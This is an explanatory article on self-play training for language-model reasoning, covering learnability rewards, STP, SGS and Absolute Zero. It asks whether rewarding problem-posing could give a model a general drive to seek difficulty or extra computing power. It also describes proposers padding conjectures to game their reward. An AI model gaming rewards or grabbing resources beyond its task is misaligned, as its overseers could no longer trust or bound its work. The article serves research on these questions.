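# Language models rewarded for posing learnable problems: self-play for reasoning and the question of a drive toward capability

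## Self-play with a model that sets its own problems

In self-play, a computer program learns from tasks or opponents that it or a copy of it supplies. Researchers used self-play for checkers in the 1950s, backgammon in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s. The method suits board games because the rules determine who won and every game produces new positions. Mathematics and programming have no opponent to beat, so a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* attempts them. The two can be separate models or two roles of a single model.

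Since 2024 several research groups have built systems of this kind out of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these systems give the proposer a *learnability reward*, which it earns for problems that the current solver gets right sometimes but not always. After many rounds of training, a model may simply have become good at writing exercises. It may also have acquired a tendency to seek harder problems, or more ability, in situations where nobody wanted it to. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

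### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle. The training program gives the model a problem, samples several answers (each attempt is a *rollout*), and scores them. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes this process at the level of single tokens, where those that lead to good outcomes gain probability and the others lose it. The "reward" is only the score. The model need not know about it or want it, since the score affects the model only by changing its weights.

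In the older method, a second model produces the scores by predicting which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, replaced that second model with a checking program, called a *verifier*, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, the verifier may compare the final answer with a known one in mathematics, or run the code against a set of tests in programming; the score is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1-Zero model, which learned by trial and error, without being taught how to reach a solution, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

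RLVR therefore does not need worked solutions, but it still needs problems, and people write most of them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both writes and solves code puzzles. Zhao, Wu and colleagues doubt that experts can keep writing enough problems as models improve. Developers already spend millions of pounds on new datasets of suitable difficulty for the latest models, according to *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025).

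### Why intermediate difficulty gives a signal

"Suitable" has a fairly exact meaning here. Take GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR method. For each problem it samples a group of rollouts and compares every score with the group's average. If *r* is the score of one rollout, the update weights that rollout by its *advantage*:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), so the update doesn't favor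 any answer over another.

The share of correct rollouts on a problem is its *solve rate*, *p*. For scores of 0 and 1 the variance is p(1 − p), and Foster and colleagues use this quantity as their definition of learnability:

| Solve rate p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |

Another drawback of a problem at p = 0.1 is that a group of eight rollouts on it will contain no correct answer about 43% of the time, and the solver will learn nothing from that group. At p = 0.5, the chance that all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong is below 1%.

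How much the middle of the range matters depends on the method and the assumptions. Foster and colleagues prove, for several methods and under simplifying assumptions, that the gain from one update cannot exceed a quantity proportional to p(1 − p). This is only an upper bound, so a problem in the middle of the range can still teach little. They also find that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the link between variance and the expected size of the update. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result for GRPO by assuming that all correct answers to a problem pull the weights in about the same direction. The pull then scales with the square root of p(1 − p), which is 0.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. This still peaks in the middle, but the peak is flatter than that of p(1 − p). Both analyses find no signal at p = 0 or p =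 1.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) draws a parallel with the "zone of proximal development" in education, meaning tasks just beyond what a learner can do easily. Models trained only on problems with middling solve rates overtook ordinary GRPO in less than half as many updates. Foster and colleagues likewise prioritized high-variance problems. With one training method, accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 19.1% to 21.8%. With GRPO on a larger collection of problems, average accuracy rose from 35.5% to 37.1%. These gains in final accuracy are modest, and the reduction in training steps, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, is more striking.

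Training on problems near the hard end also risks reinforcing lucky guesses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight tries, then trained on each group separately. The medium group gave the largest gains, and a mixture of easy and medium problems beat the full dataset, which included the hard ones. Some of the rare successes on hard problems were accidents. On one geometry question, the model wrote only the answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the verifier accepted it. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, so training can reinforce a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

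With ordinary methods of this type, a model learns nothing from problems it fails to solve. *LatentRevise* (2026) presents one attempt to recover a signal from groups in which every rollout fails. Without such a technique the model can get stuck, and Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) start from this situation in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*.

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as training continues. According to Kim and colleagues, a typical problem goes from unsolved, through a useful middle range, to solved. *DAPO* (2025), which documents an open training system, reports that the number of fully solved problems keeps rising during training, so less and less of each batch contributes to learning. The system discards every problem with a solve rate of 0 or 1 and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This works as long as the collection still has problems in the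 middle range. A proposer could instead write new ones, guided by the solver's current solve rate.

However, the solve rate measures how well the solver did on a problem before training on it, not how much it gained from the training. Foster and colleagues found that training on highly learnable problems does not always raise test performance, so a learnability reward is a proxy for improvement. Sundaram and colleagues instead gave the proposer a *grounded reward*, based on the solver's measured gain on a fixed set of real problems.

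### Alice and Bob

The idea of rewarding a proposer for another learner's difficulty is older than its use on language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent, for example in a maze with a door, a key and a light switch. Alice proposes a task by doing it. Alice moves about, changes some things and stops; Bob must then either undo the changes or, after a reset of the maze, reproduce them. Their rewards are

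R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_Max − t_A, with t_Max the length limit of the whole episode.

The maze experiments used a limit of 80 steps and γ = 0.1. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25, Alice earns 1.5 and Bob −2.5. If Bob also takes 10, Alice earns nothing. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the remaining 70 steps and Alice earns 6. But if Alice spends 40 steps on a task that Bob fails, t_B is also 40 and Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet complete. Once Bob has mastered that task, Alice stops earning reward for it and needs a new one.

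Alice thus gets a high reward when Bob fails, whereas a learnability reward gives nothing for a problem the solver never solves. Alice can be rewarded this way in the version with a reset because Bob can in principle repeat whatever she has just done. A language model, however, can write a question that has no answer, and a reward for defeating the solver would favour such questions.

In the maze, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two and three, though no one had programmed this sequence. The practice helped Bob learn separate target tasks in fewer episodes than training on those tasks alone. Self-play mostly performed about as well as other methods that encourage exploration, and did clearly better on a task from the strategy game StarCraft. When Alice acted at random in a simple corridor, Bob benefited early on but did worse later, because random tasks never required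 him to travel far. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, fully predictable world, the game can reach equilibrium only when Bob knows the quickest route between any two states. Alice's reward is then zero, so in this idealised case the proposer stops being rewarded when the solver has nothing left to learn.

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, brought a proposer and a solver to language models with a system called eva. They used it for preference training, where a reward model grades open-ended answers, so there was no solve rate to use. Instead, the proposer (which they call the "creator") scores each existing prompt by the gap between the best and worst grades among the solver's answers, samples prompts in proportion to that gap, and writes variations on them. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the solver, one round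 of this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1%. Training on new prompts, mainly of human origin, raised it to 59.8%. Other ways of selecting prompts for eva to rewrite did less well, with a win rate of 54.8% when they were chosen by the variance of the grades and 52.3% when the smallest gaps were favoured. eva did not use a reward to train the proposer itself, which Ye and colleagues left to future work.

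Neither eva nor the Alice and Bob system could show how a reward for posing problems affects a general-purpose model. In eva, the proposer was not trained with such a reward. Alice was, but Alice and Bob had separate weights, and only Bob went on to perform the target tasks. In Absolute Zero, a single language model both proposes and solves problems, and both rewards update the same weights. Whatever the model learns from the proposer's reward could therefore affect its behaviour on other tasks.

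### Three possible results of the training

Suppose training rewards a language model for writing problems of learnable difficulty. The central question is whether the model then seeks harder problems or greater capability across settings, even when nobody asks it to or when doing so has drawbacks. The training may instead change only what the model writes when asked for problems.

There are at least three possible results. The model may have gained a *skill*: it can write hard, solvable problems on request, and can equally well refrain. It may have acquired a *role-bound habit*, a tendency that appears only when the prompt resembles the one in training. Or it may have acquired a *general drive*, a tendency to seek difficulty or capability that persists across settings. Combinations are possible, and a drive would almost certainly come with some skill. A rising reward for the proposer during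 training fits all of them, so the training curves cannot settle the matter. Other situations could:

| Situation | Skill only | Role-bound habit | General drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer prompt from training, with an added request for an easy problem | Writes an easy problem | Tends to write a hard one anyway | Tends to write a hard one anyway |
| A teacher asks in ordinary words for an easy worksheet | Writes an easy worksheet | Writes an easy worksheet | Tends to make it harder than requested |
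| A choice between an easy and a hard task, with equal credit for both | Chooses as before training | Chooses as before training | Chooses the hard task more often |
| A routine job, with a chance to obtain computing power or practice that the job does not need | Behaves as before training | Behaves as before training | Takes the chance more often, even at some cost to the job |

Only the hypothesis of a general drive predicts a change in the model's behaviour when nobody asks it for a problem. The natural comparison is with the *base model*, the pretrained model from which the training run started, since a language model may favour ambitious tasks simply because of the text it has read. A better comparison would add a copy that received the same amount of RLVR on ready-made problems but never acted as proposer. Without this copy, an effect of learning to solve problems could be mistaken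 for an effect of learning to pose them.

Even a real change in the last two situations would not show why the model seeks capability. It might seek capability as a means to another goal, as an agent with a long translation to finish may look for a better dictionary. Added capability helps with a great many goals, so this behaviour can arise in a model that has never written a problem. Alice and Bob are a simple example. Sukhbaatar and colleagues observe that both benefit from more control over their environment, although neither reward measures control directly. Seeking capability for its own sake would be more surprising, and it would be stronger evidence of a drive.

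Researchers could distinguish a model that seeks capability for its own sake from one that seeks it only as a means by testing a case where extra capability has no use. They could give the model a short task that it already performs perfectly, with no further tasks to follow, and offer it practice that would delay the result. A model that seeks capability only as a means has no reason to accept, provided it understands the situation. If the model still accepts repeatedly and across unrelated tasks, usefulness doesn't explain the choice.

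## Provers that invent their own theorems: Minimo, STP and self-guided self-play

Unanswerable questions are much easier to handle in formal mathematics than in ordinary language. In a proof language such as Lean or Isabelle, statements and proofs are code, and the verifier accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The proposer therefore only has to supply a statement, and nobody needs to know in advance whether it is true. If the solver finds a proof that the verifier accepts, the statement is true.

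When a prover finds no proof, the statement may be false or just too hard for it. The verifier can confirm that a proved statement is true, but not that it was worth proving.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns mathematics starting only from axioms. Its model starts with random weights, without pretraining on proofs or any other text. The experiments covered propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

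Each round begins with the model writing conjectures, statements it has yet to prove. A model with random weights would normally produce gibberish, so the program lets it choose only symbols that keep the statement well formed, though the statement may still be false. The model then looks for a proof by tree search, trying a step, checking what remains to be proved, and branching again. The same network rates the possible next steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is.

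When a search succeeds, the program estimates the conjecture's difficulty from the probability the model assigns to the proof. A conjecture counts as hard if the model would rarely have written its proof without the search. The model trains on the proofs and on the conjectures labeled with their difficulty, so the program can ask for hard ones in the next round. Which conjectures are hard but provable changes as training makes the model better at proving. Failed searches also supply training data, because they have often proved something else along the way, and the program relabels that result as if it had been the goal.

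In all three domains, the model improved at finding proofs and at writing conjectures that were true and challenging. But the setting was small. Dong and Ma (2025) note in *STP* that Minimo works in a simplified language with a finite set of possible proof steps, and that it trained for only five rounds.

### STP: conjectures the solver can barely prove

Dong and Ma's system, STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), works in full Lean and Isabelle and starts from language models already trained on mathematics. The usual way to improve such a model is expert iteration, which samples many proofs for a fixed list of statements, trains the model on the correct ones, and repeats. Eventually this produces too few new correct proofs to train on. At one checkpoint in the Isabelle experiments, the model made 2.5 million attempts at the statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct. STP found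 correct proofs for at least 47% of the conjectures it generated itself.

One model both proposes theorems and proves them. To propose one, it receives a theorem that it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (an auxiliary result) that the proof uses. The prompt labels this theorem as easy and leaves a space, labelled hard, for a new one. Before self-play begins, the model learns this format from libraries of human-written proofs. Each training example pairs two theorems from the same file that use the same lemma, and the model has to write the later one.

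The solver then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. To enter the proposer's training data, a conjecture must meet three conditions:

- Its solve rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight correct proofs.
- A correct proof uses the lemma from the prompt.
- The length of its shortest proof, divided by the length of the statement, is not in the lowest 20% of the remaining conjectures.

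The model trains to write conjectures like the ones that survive. This works much like a learnability reward, but it favours harder problems than p(1 − p), which peaks at a solve rate of 1/2. As solver, the model trains on correct proofs of statements with a solve rate below 1/2.

Some of the conjectures are sensible exercises. From the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the model produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. This is harder to prove, but expanding the power still works. From the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, the model conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but weaker than the original theorem. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

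The main run in Lean lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best earlier result with expert iteration was 13.2%, but it came from a different model. The Isabelle experiments give a fairer comparison. Dong and Ma took checkpoints from an STP run and continued training from each with expert iteration instead. Each time, STP proved more with the same number of attempts. The low percentage on LeanWorkbook also partly reflects flaws in the statements. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption.

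The gains carried over to other tests. The final model proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems, with 3,200 attempts per problem. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point by ordinary reinforcement learning proved 54.9%. The difference was smaller on the college-level ProofNet, 23.9% against 22.0%. To see how much the conjectures contributed, Dong and Ma repeated the last stage of training without the proofs of conjectures. With 128 attempts per problem, the score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F and from 19.5% to 17.4% on ProofNet.

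After self-play, Dong and Ma return to the base model and train it on the original examples and the proofs that self-play produced. They do something similar periodically during self-play so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills. The final prover therefore benefits from the proofs, but its weights never go through the training that favoured barely provable conjectures. Even if the proposer had acquired a preference for difficult conjectures, this procedure would have discarded most of it.

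### Hard but pointless

Early versions of STP had diversity collapse. After several rounds, the proposer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when the seed came from number theory, partly because LeanWorkbook contains so many inequalities. Dong and Ma then gave more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements still unproved, as measured by the model's internal representations. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which presents another method of generating Lean statements, still lists narrowing to specific topics and unstable training among STP's weaknesses.

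Conjectures can also become more complicated without becoming any deeper. This happened in Minimo, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, and it is the reason for STP's rule about the length of proofs. A sample output in Dong and Ma's appendix gives an idea of the problem. For positive numbers a, b and c with a + b + c = 1, it asserts both of these:

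a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4

1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4

In the first line, the terms simplify to 1/a, 1/b and 1/c, each greater than 1, so their sum exceeds 3. In the second line, every denominator equals 1, so the sum is 3. The bound of 3/4 is therefore very loose, though the formulas look complicated.

This conjecture is merely padded. Padding can also make a statement hard to prove. Take the claim that for every whole number n ≥ 0, at least one of the following holds:

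- n⁷ − n is divisible by 7;
- n is the sum of two squares;
- n² + n + 1 is prime;
- 2ⁿ > n³.

The first clause is true for every n, and the other three all fail at n = 7. The simplest proof is to pick the first clause and prove it. Suppose the solver picks a clause at random and always proves the first one when it picks it. Its solve rate is then 1/4, which is within STP's range. If the proposer had written only the first clause, the solve rate would have been 1 and the conjecture would have been useless to the proposer. Yet the first clause alone is the better theorem, because the longer claim follows from it and is weaker. The extra clauses only make the solver guess which one to prove. A good solver would not choose at random, but the extra clauses only have to mislead it some of the time.

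STP's length rule works against padded statements like these, because padding makes the statement several times as long but hardly lengthens the proof, which lowers the ratio of proof length to statement length. But the rule always removes the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratios, so if most of the conjectures in a round are padded, most of the padded ones will pass.

### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play long enough to observe this drift, to which they attribute the plateaus in earlier systems. To counter it, their system, self-guided self-play (SGS), adds a third role, a *guide* that scores the quality of each new statement. The proposer, solver and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained for Lean. The proposer and solver then train separately, while the guide stays fixed after brief training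 in formatting its scores.

SGS works towards a fixed list of 3,323 target problems. Bailey and colleagues had removed the easy ones and tried to remove any that were false. In each round the proposer sees every target that the solver has not yet solved, one at a time, and writes a related statement for each. The prompt asks for something useful for proving the target and simpler to prove. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement. The proposer's reward is a product:

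R = R_solve × R_guide

With s as the solve rate, R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The largest possible value is 7/8, for a statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts. The guide contributes

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0.

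The four-clause claim above would have R_solve = 0.75. But it joins several unrelated clauses with "or", which counts as complexity 3 or 4 under the guide's instructions, so its reward would be 0. A lemma with the same solve rate, a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises would have a guide score of 7 and a reward of 5.25 (before the program rescales rewards within the batch).

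After 6.3 million generations, this 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter relative solved in four attempts each. That comparison is lopsided, because the small model had trained on these problems and attempted each about 1,600 times. Comparing SGS with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is more informative. The eventual solve rate, estimated from fitted curves, was 7% higher for SGS. SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the ordinary run never solved, but it had 8 million generations, compared with 4 million for the ordinary run. STP led at first, but SGS overtook it after about a million generations.

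Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide score | Proposer trains | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best; fitted limit 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted limit 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than "no guide", better than ordinary training |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary training |

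Without the guide, the proposer began to write statements like the four-clause example. Eventually more than 80% of its statements had conclusions that join alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The solver could prove more of these statements than of those written under the guide, so it had more to train on, but it solved fewer of the target problems.

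The drift did only modest harm, however. The fitted limits differ by 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1%, though the full system led throughout the run. Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a larger difference. Without a target, it wrote many statements of suitable difficulty that did not improve the solver's results. Training the proposer also helped, because the solver soon mastered what a frozen proposer could write.

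Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions by hand. During a long trial run, they read the proposer's output, identified its flaws and told the guide to penalise them. SGS therefore produces few "or" statements partly because the guide penalises them directly, so the solve rate on the targets is better evidence that the guide helps. A fixed guide may also miss kinds of padding that did not occur in the trial run. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide will also have to learn for SGS to solve the hardest problems.

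The proposer was prompted for a lemma useful for the target both with and without the guide. Without the guide, no part of the reward depended on usefulness, and the proposer's output drifted away from that part of the request. Training had changed how the model responded to its usual prompt, which is consistent with a habit tied to the proposer role. The experiment did not test what the model would do in other settings.

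The solver can also cause the system to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, which compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, its attempts at a given problem became nearly identical. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer earns nothing, and SGS performed no better than CISPO alone. They avoided the problem with a simpler method that trains only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most 1/2.

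### When the set of proved theorems keeps growing

Chen and Li ask under what conditions self-play can go on producing new theorems. They treat the set of all theorems as a graph. An edge connects two theorems if every solver of the kind under study has a similar success rate on both. The proposer in their basic model takes a random step from a known theorem to a neighbour. It has no reward and does not learn. Their result rests on five assumptions:

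1. There is a starting supply of theorems with known proofs.
2. After training on a collection of theorems with known proofs, the solver succeeds with probability at least p on all but a fraction ε of theorems drawn from the same distribution.
3. Success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the edge ends in the set belong to edges that lead out of it.

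The argument then proceeds one step at a time. If the solver proves a theorem with probability p, it proves each neighbour with probability at least p/2. Repeated attempts will therefore find a proof of the neighbour. Training on that proof brings the success rate on theorems of this kind back up to p, and the proposer can take another step. Chen and Li show that the guaranteed number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

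((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

This factor exceeds 1, making growth exponential, whenever ε < 1/(2κ²). With κ = 2, the training error must be below 12.5%. At an error of 5%, the factor is about 1.18, and the guaranteed number grows about 139-fold over 30 rounds. Chen and Li assume that theorems are well connected and do not derive this for Lean. If real theorems form clusters with few links between them, the guarantee does not apply.

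Exponential growth can also be worth very little. A proposer can take one true clause and ten irrelevant ones and build 1,024 different true statements by attaching any selection of the ten with "or". Chen and Li therefore also consider how widely the solver's knowledge is spread, by counting the theorems within τ steps of something the solver can prove. If two solvers each know six theorems, but one solver's are all in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more theorems within reach.

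To encourage such spread, they define the diversity of a training distribution D as

Div(D) = 1 / Σₓ (D_τ(x)² / π(x))

where D_τ(x) is the probability of being at theorem x after starting from D and taking τ random steps, and π(x) is the share of time that the random walk spends at x in the long run. Suppose all theorems have equal π. If the walk ends up spread evenly over the whole graph, the diversity is 1, the maximum. If it remains spread over only half of the graph, the diversity is 1/2.

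Their improved proposer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise this quantity, so it crosses the links between clusters more often. For a special type of graph, with clusters of M theorems that each connect to r other clusters, the number of steps that guarantees a given diversity falls by a factor of order M/r² when M is large. The proof compares upper limits for the two proposers, so the basic one could be faster than its limit suggests.

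A more diverse set of theorems is not necessarily more useful. Each of these systems uses something other than difficulty to steer towards good mathematics, such as a rule about length, a list of unsolved targets or instructions that people wrote for the guide. A conjecture can have a low but positive solve rate because it is deep or because it contains irrelevant clauses, and irrelevant clauses are easier to write. If training on solve rates alone did produce a general drive, it might therefore be a drive to make problems awkward for the solver rather than a drive towards greater capability.

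## Absolute Zero: one model that writes and solves code puzzles

Puzzles about computer programs avoid the ambiguity of a failed proof search, because running the program gives the answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, relies on this. One language model both writes short Python programs and solves puzzles about them, and a Python interpreter computes the correct answers. "Absolute Zero" refers to the general approach, in which a model learns only from problems it sets itself, and AZR is its first implementation.

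### Three puzzles from one program

The basic unit is a triplet of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Here is a made-up example:

```python
def f(s):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        n = n + 1 if c in "aeiou" else 2 * n
    return n
```

The program reads a word letter by letter. It adds 1 to the total for a vowel and doubles the total for any other letter. For "banana" the total goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, so the output is 7. Hiding one part of the triplet makes a puzzle:

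| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must find | Test of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and "banana" | The output, 7 | It equals the true output |
| Abduction | The program and 7 | An input | The program returns 7 for it |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a hint | A program | It gives the right outputs for inputs the solver has not seen |

An abduction puzzle can have several right answers. Here "aaaaaaa" works as well as "banana", so the verifier runs the program on the solver's answer and compares only the outputs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the solver had to find a list of numbers and a target for which a program would return 1. It tried several lists before finding one that worked, which was different from the proposer's.

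The same program can be hard in one type of task and easy in another. Deduction with the vowel program takes careful counting, but a solver can find an input for any given output by typing that many a's.

Induction tasks include a hint because infinitely many programs fit any short list of examples. The proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes a set of inputs (ten in a published example) and a message describing what the program does. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs. The program it writes must work on the other half, so a solver that only listed the visible pairs in a lookup table would fail.

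The verifier does not check the reasoning that led to an answer. One published induction task required a program that sorts a list, multiplies the smallest number by the length of the list, the next by one less and so on, and adds the results. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the correct output is 20. In its reasoning trace, the model used the wrong multipliers, got 10, and attributed the mismatch to a possible error in the examples. It still went on to write a correct program, which earns the full reward.

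### From proposal to weight update

Zhao and colleagues supplied a single triplet to start, a program that returns its input unchanged, with "Hello World" as both input and output. The base model could have started without it. Before training begins, the base model writes more triplets until it has 256, or four batches of 64. These fill two stores of past tasks, or *buffers*, one for deduction and one for abduction. For the third buffer, the model writes inputs and messages to go with the same programs. The weights do not change during this stage.

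Suppose a training step now calls for a new deduction task. The training program draws six triplets at random from the deduction buffer and shows them to the model as examples, with a request for something different and difficult. The model replies with the vowel program and the input "banana". The interpreter then checks three things:

1. The program runs on the input without an error and returns something.
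2. It does not use any module on a list of forbidden ones.
3. It returns the same output when run a second time.

The third check is light, since a program that returned an odd result one time in ten would still pass about 82% of the time. However, the list of forbidden modules includes the usual sources of varying results, such as random numbers and the clock. It also includes two modules for hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse. Zhao and colleagues give safety as the reason for the list, but it also stops the proposer from using the hashing modules to write abduction puzzles whose answers nobody could find in practice.

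Every deduction or abduction puzzle that passes has at least one answer, because the proposer had to supply an input that works. The same was true of Alice's tasks in the maze. But a puzzle can pass the checks without being worth solving. Some programs gave away the answer in a variable outside the main function, and Zhao and colleagues left these in after finding that removing such variables lowered performance.

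The vowel program passes and enters the deduction buffer, where it can serve as an example for later proposals. It stays there even if it is too easy or too hard to earn a reward. To measure its difficulty, the same model attempts it eight times in the solver role. If two attempts give 7, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If the program had failed one of the checks, the reward would have been −1.

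In the second half of the step, the model acts as solver and tries the new puzzles. If too few are valid to fill the batch, the training program adds old puzzles from the buffer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.5, and a badly formatted answer gets −1.

A full batch contains 64 examples for each combination of role and task type, 384 in all. AZR compares each reward *r* only with those of the same combination:

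A = (r − mean for this task type and role) / standard deviation for this task type and role

There are six baselines. To see why this helps, suppose the solver always answers in the right format and gets 80% of the deduction puzzles right but only 20% of the induction puzzles. The mean rewards are 0.7 for deduction and −0.2 for induction, both with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| | Separate baselines | One shared baseline |
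|---|---|---|
| Correct deduction answer | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong deduction answer | −2 | −1 |
| Correct induction answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong induction answer | −0.5 | −1 |

With a shared baseline, an answer's advantage would depend partly on whether its type of task was easy. The separate baselines correct for this, so a rare success at induction counts for more than a routine success at deduction.

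GRPO compares answers to the same problem. AZR's published settings use only one training answer per puzzle, so it compares answers across puzzles instead. A correct answer to a puzzle that the solver always gets right can therefore still have a positive advantage. But if the solve rate is exactly 0 or 1, the effects on the weights cancel out when averaged over all the answers the solver might give. Such puzzles add noise to training but, much as under GRPO, teach the solver nothing on average.

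The proposer's reward goes through the same calculation. If the deduction proposals in the batch have a mean reward of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the vowel program's reward of 0.75 becomes an advantage of +1. The update makes the model more likely to write that reasoning trace and program in response to that prompt.

The proposer's and solver's examples update the same weights, and each role supplies half of the batch. Training doesn't include the penalty for drifting from the base model that is common in reinforcement learning on language models. AZR also doesn't return to the base model at the end, as STP does. If practice at writing hard puzzles leaves a lasting preference for difficulty, the finished AZR model could still have it.

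### What the proposer's reward measures

With s as the solve rate in the eight attempts, the proposer's reward for a valid puzzle is

R = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Zhao and colleagues write that the model learns to propose tasks that maximise "its own learning progress", and their general framework treats the reward for proposing a task as the expected improvement from training on it. But like other learnability rewards, this one only estimates how hard the puzzle is for the solver at that moment.

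A puzzle that teaches a useful technique earns the same reward as one that the solver sometimes gets right by luck, if their solve rates are equal. Suppose practice on the vowel puzzle raises the solver from two correct attempts in eight to six. The proposer gets no reward for this improvement, and if it wrote the same puzzle again it would earn 0.25 instead of 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards new puzzles, as Alice's reward did, but a puzzle that started at the same solve rate and taught the solver nothing would keep earning 0.75.

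The reward also favours a particular level of difficulty. Let p be the true probability that the solver gets a puzzle right, and let X be the number of correct answers in n independent attempts, so that s = X/n. If all the attempts succeed, 1 − s is already 0, and the special rule for s = 1 changes nothing. The rule for s = 0 does matter, since without it a puzzle that nobody solved would earn the maximum of 1. The expected reward is therefore the average of 1 − X/n, minus the probability that every attempt fails:

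E[R] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The published settings use n = 8, which gives these values:

| True solve rate p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Variance p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver's chance of success, p, is near 0.26. A puzzle solved one time in ten earns almost as much as one solved half the time, though the variance is only about a third as large. The variance is the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but the harder puzzle earns more than four times as much. Very hard puzzles are risky for the proposer. At p = 0.01, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time and the reward is 0, but a single success brings 0.875.

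Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the location of the peak:

p* = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1))

| Number of attempts n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
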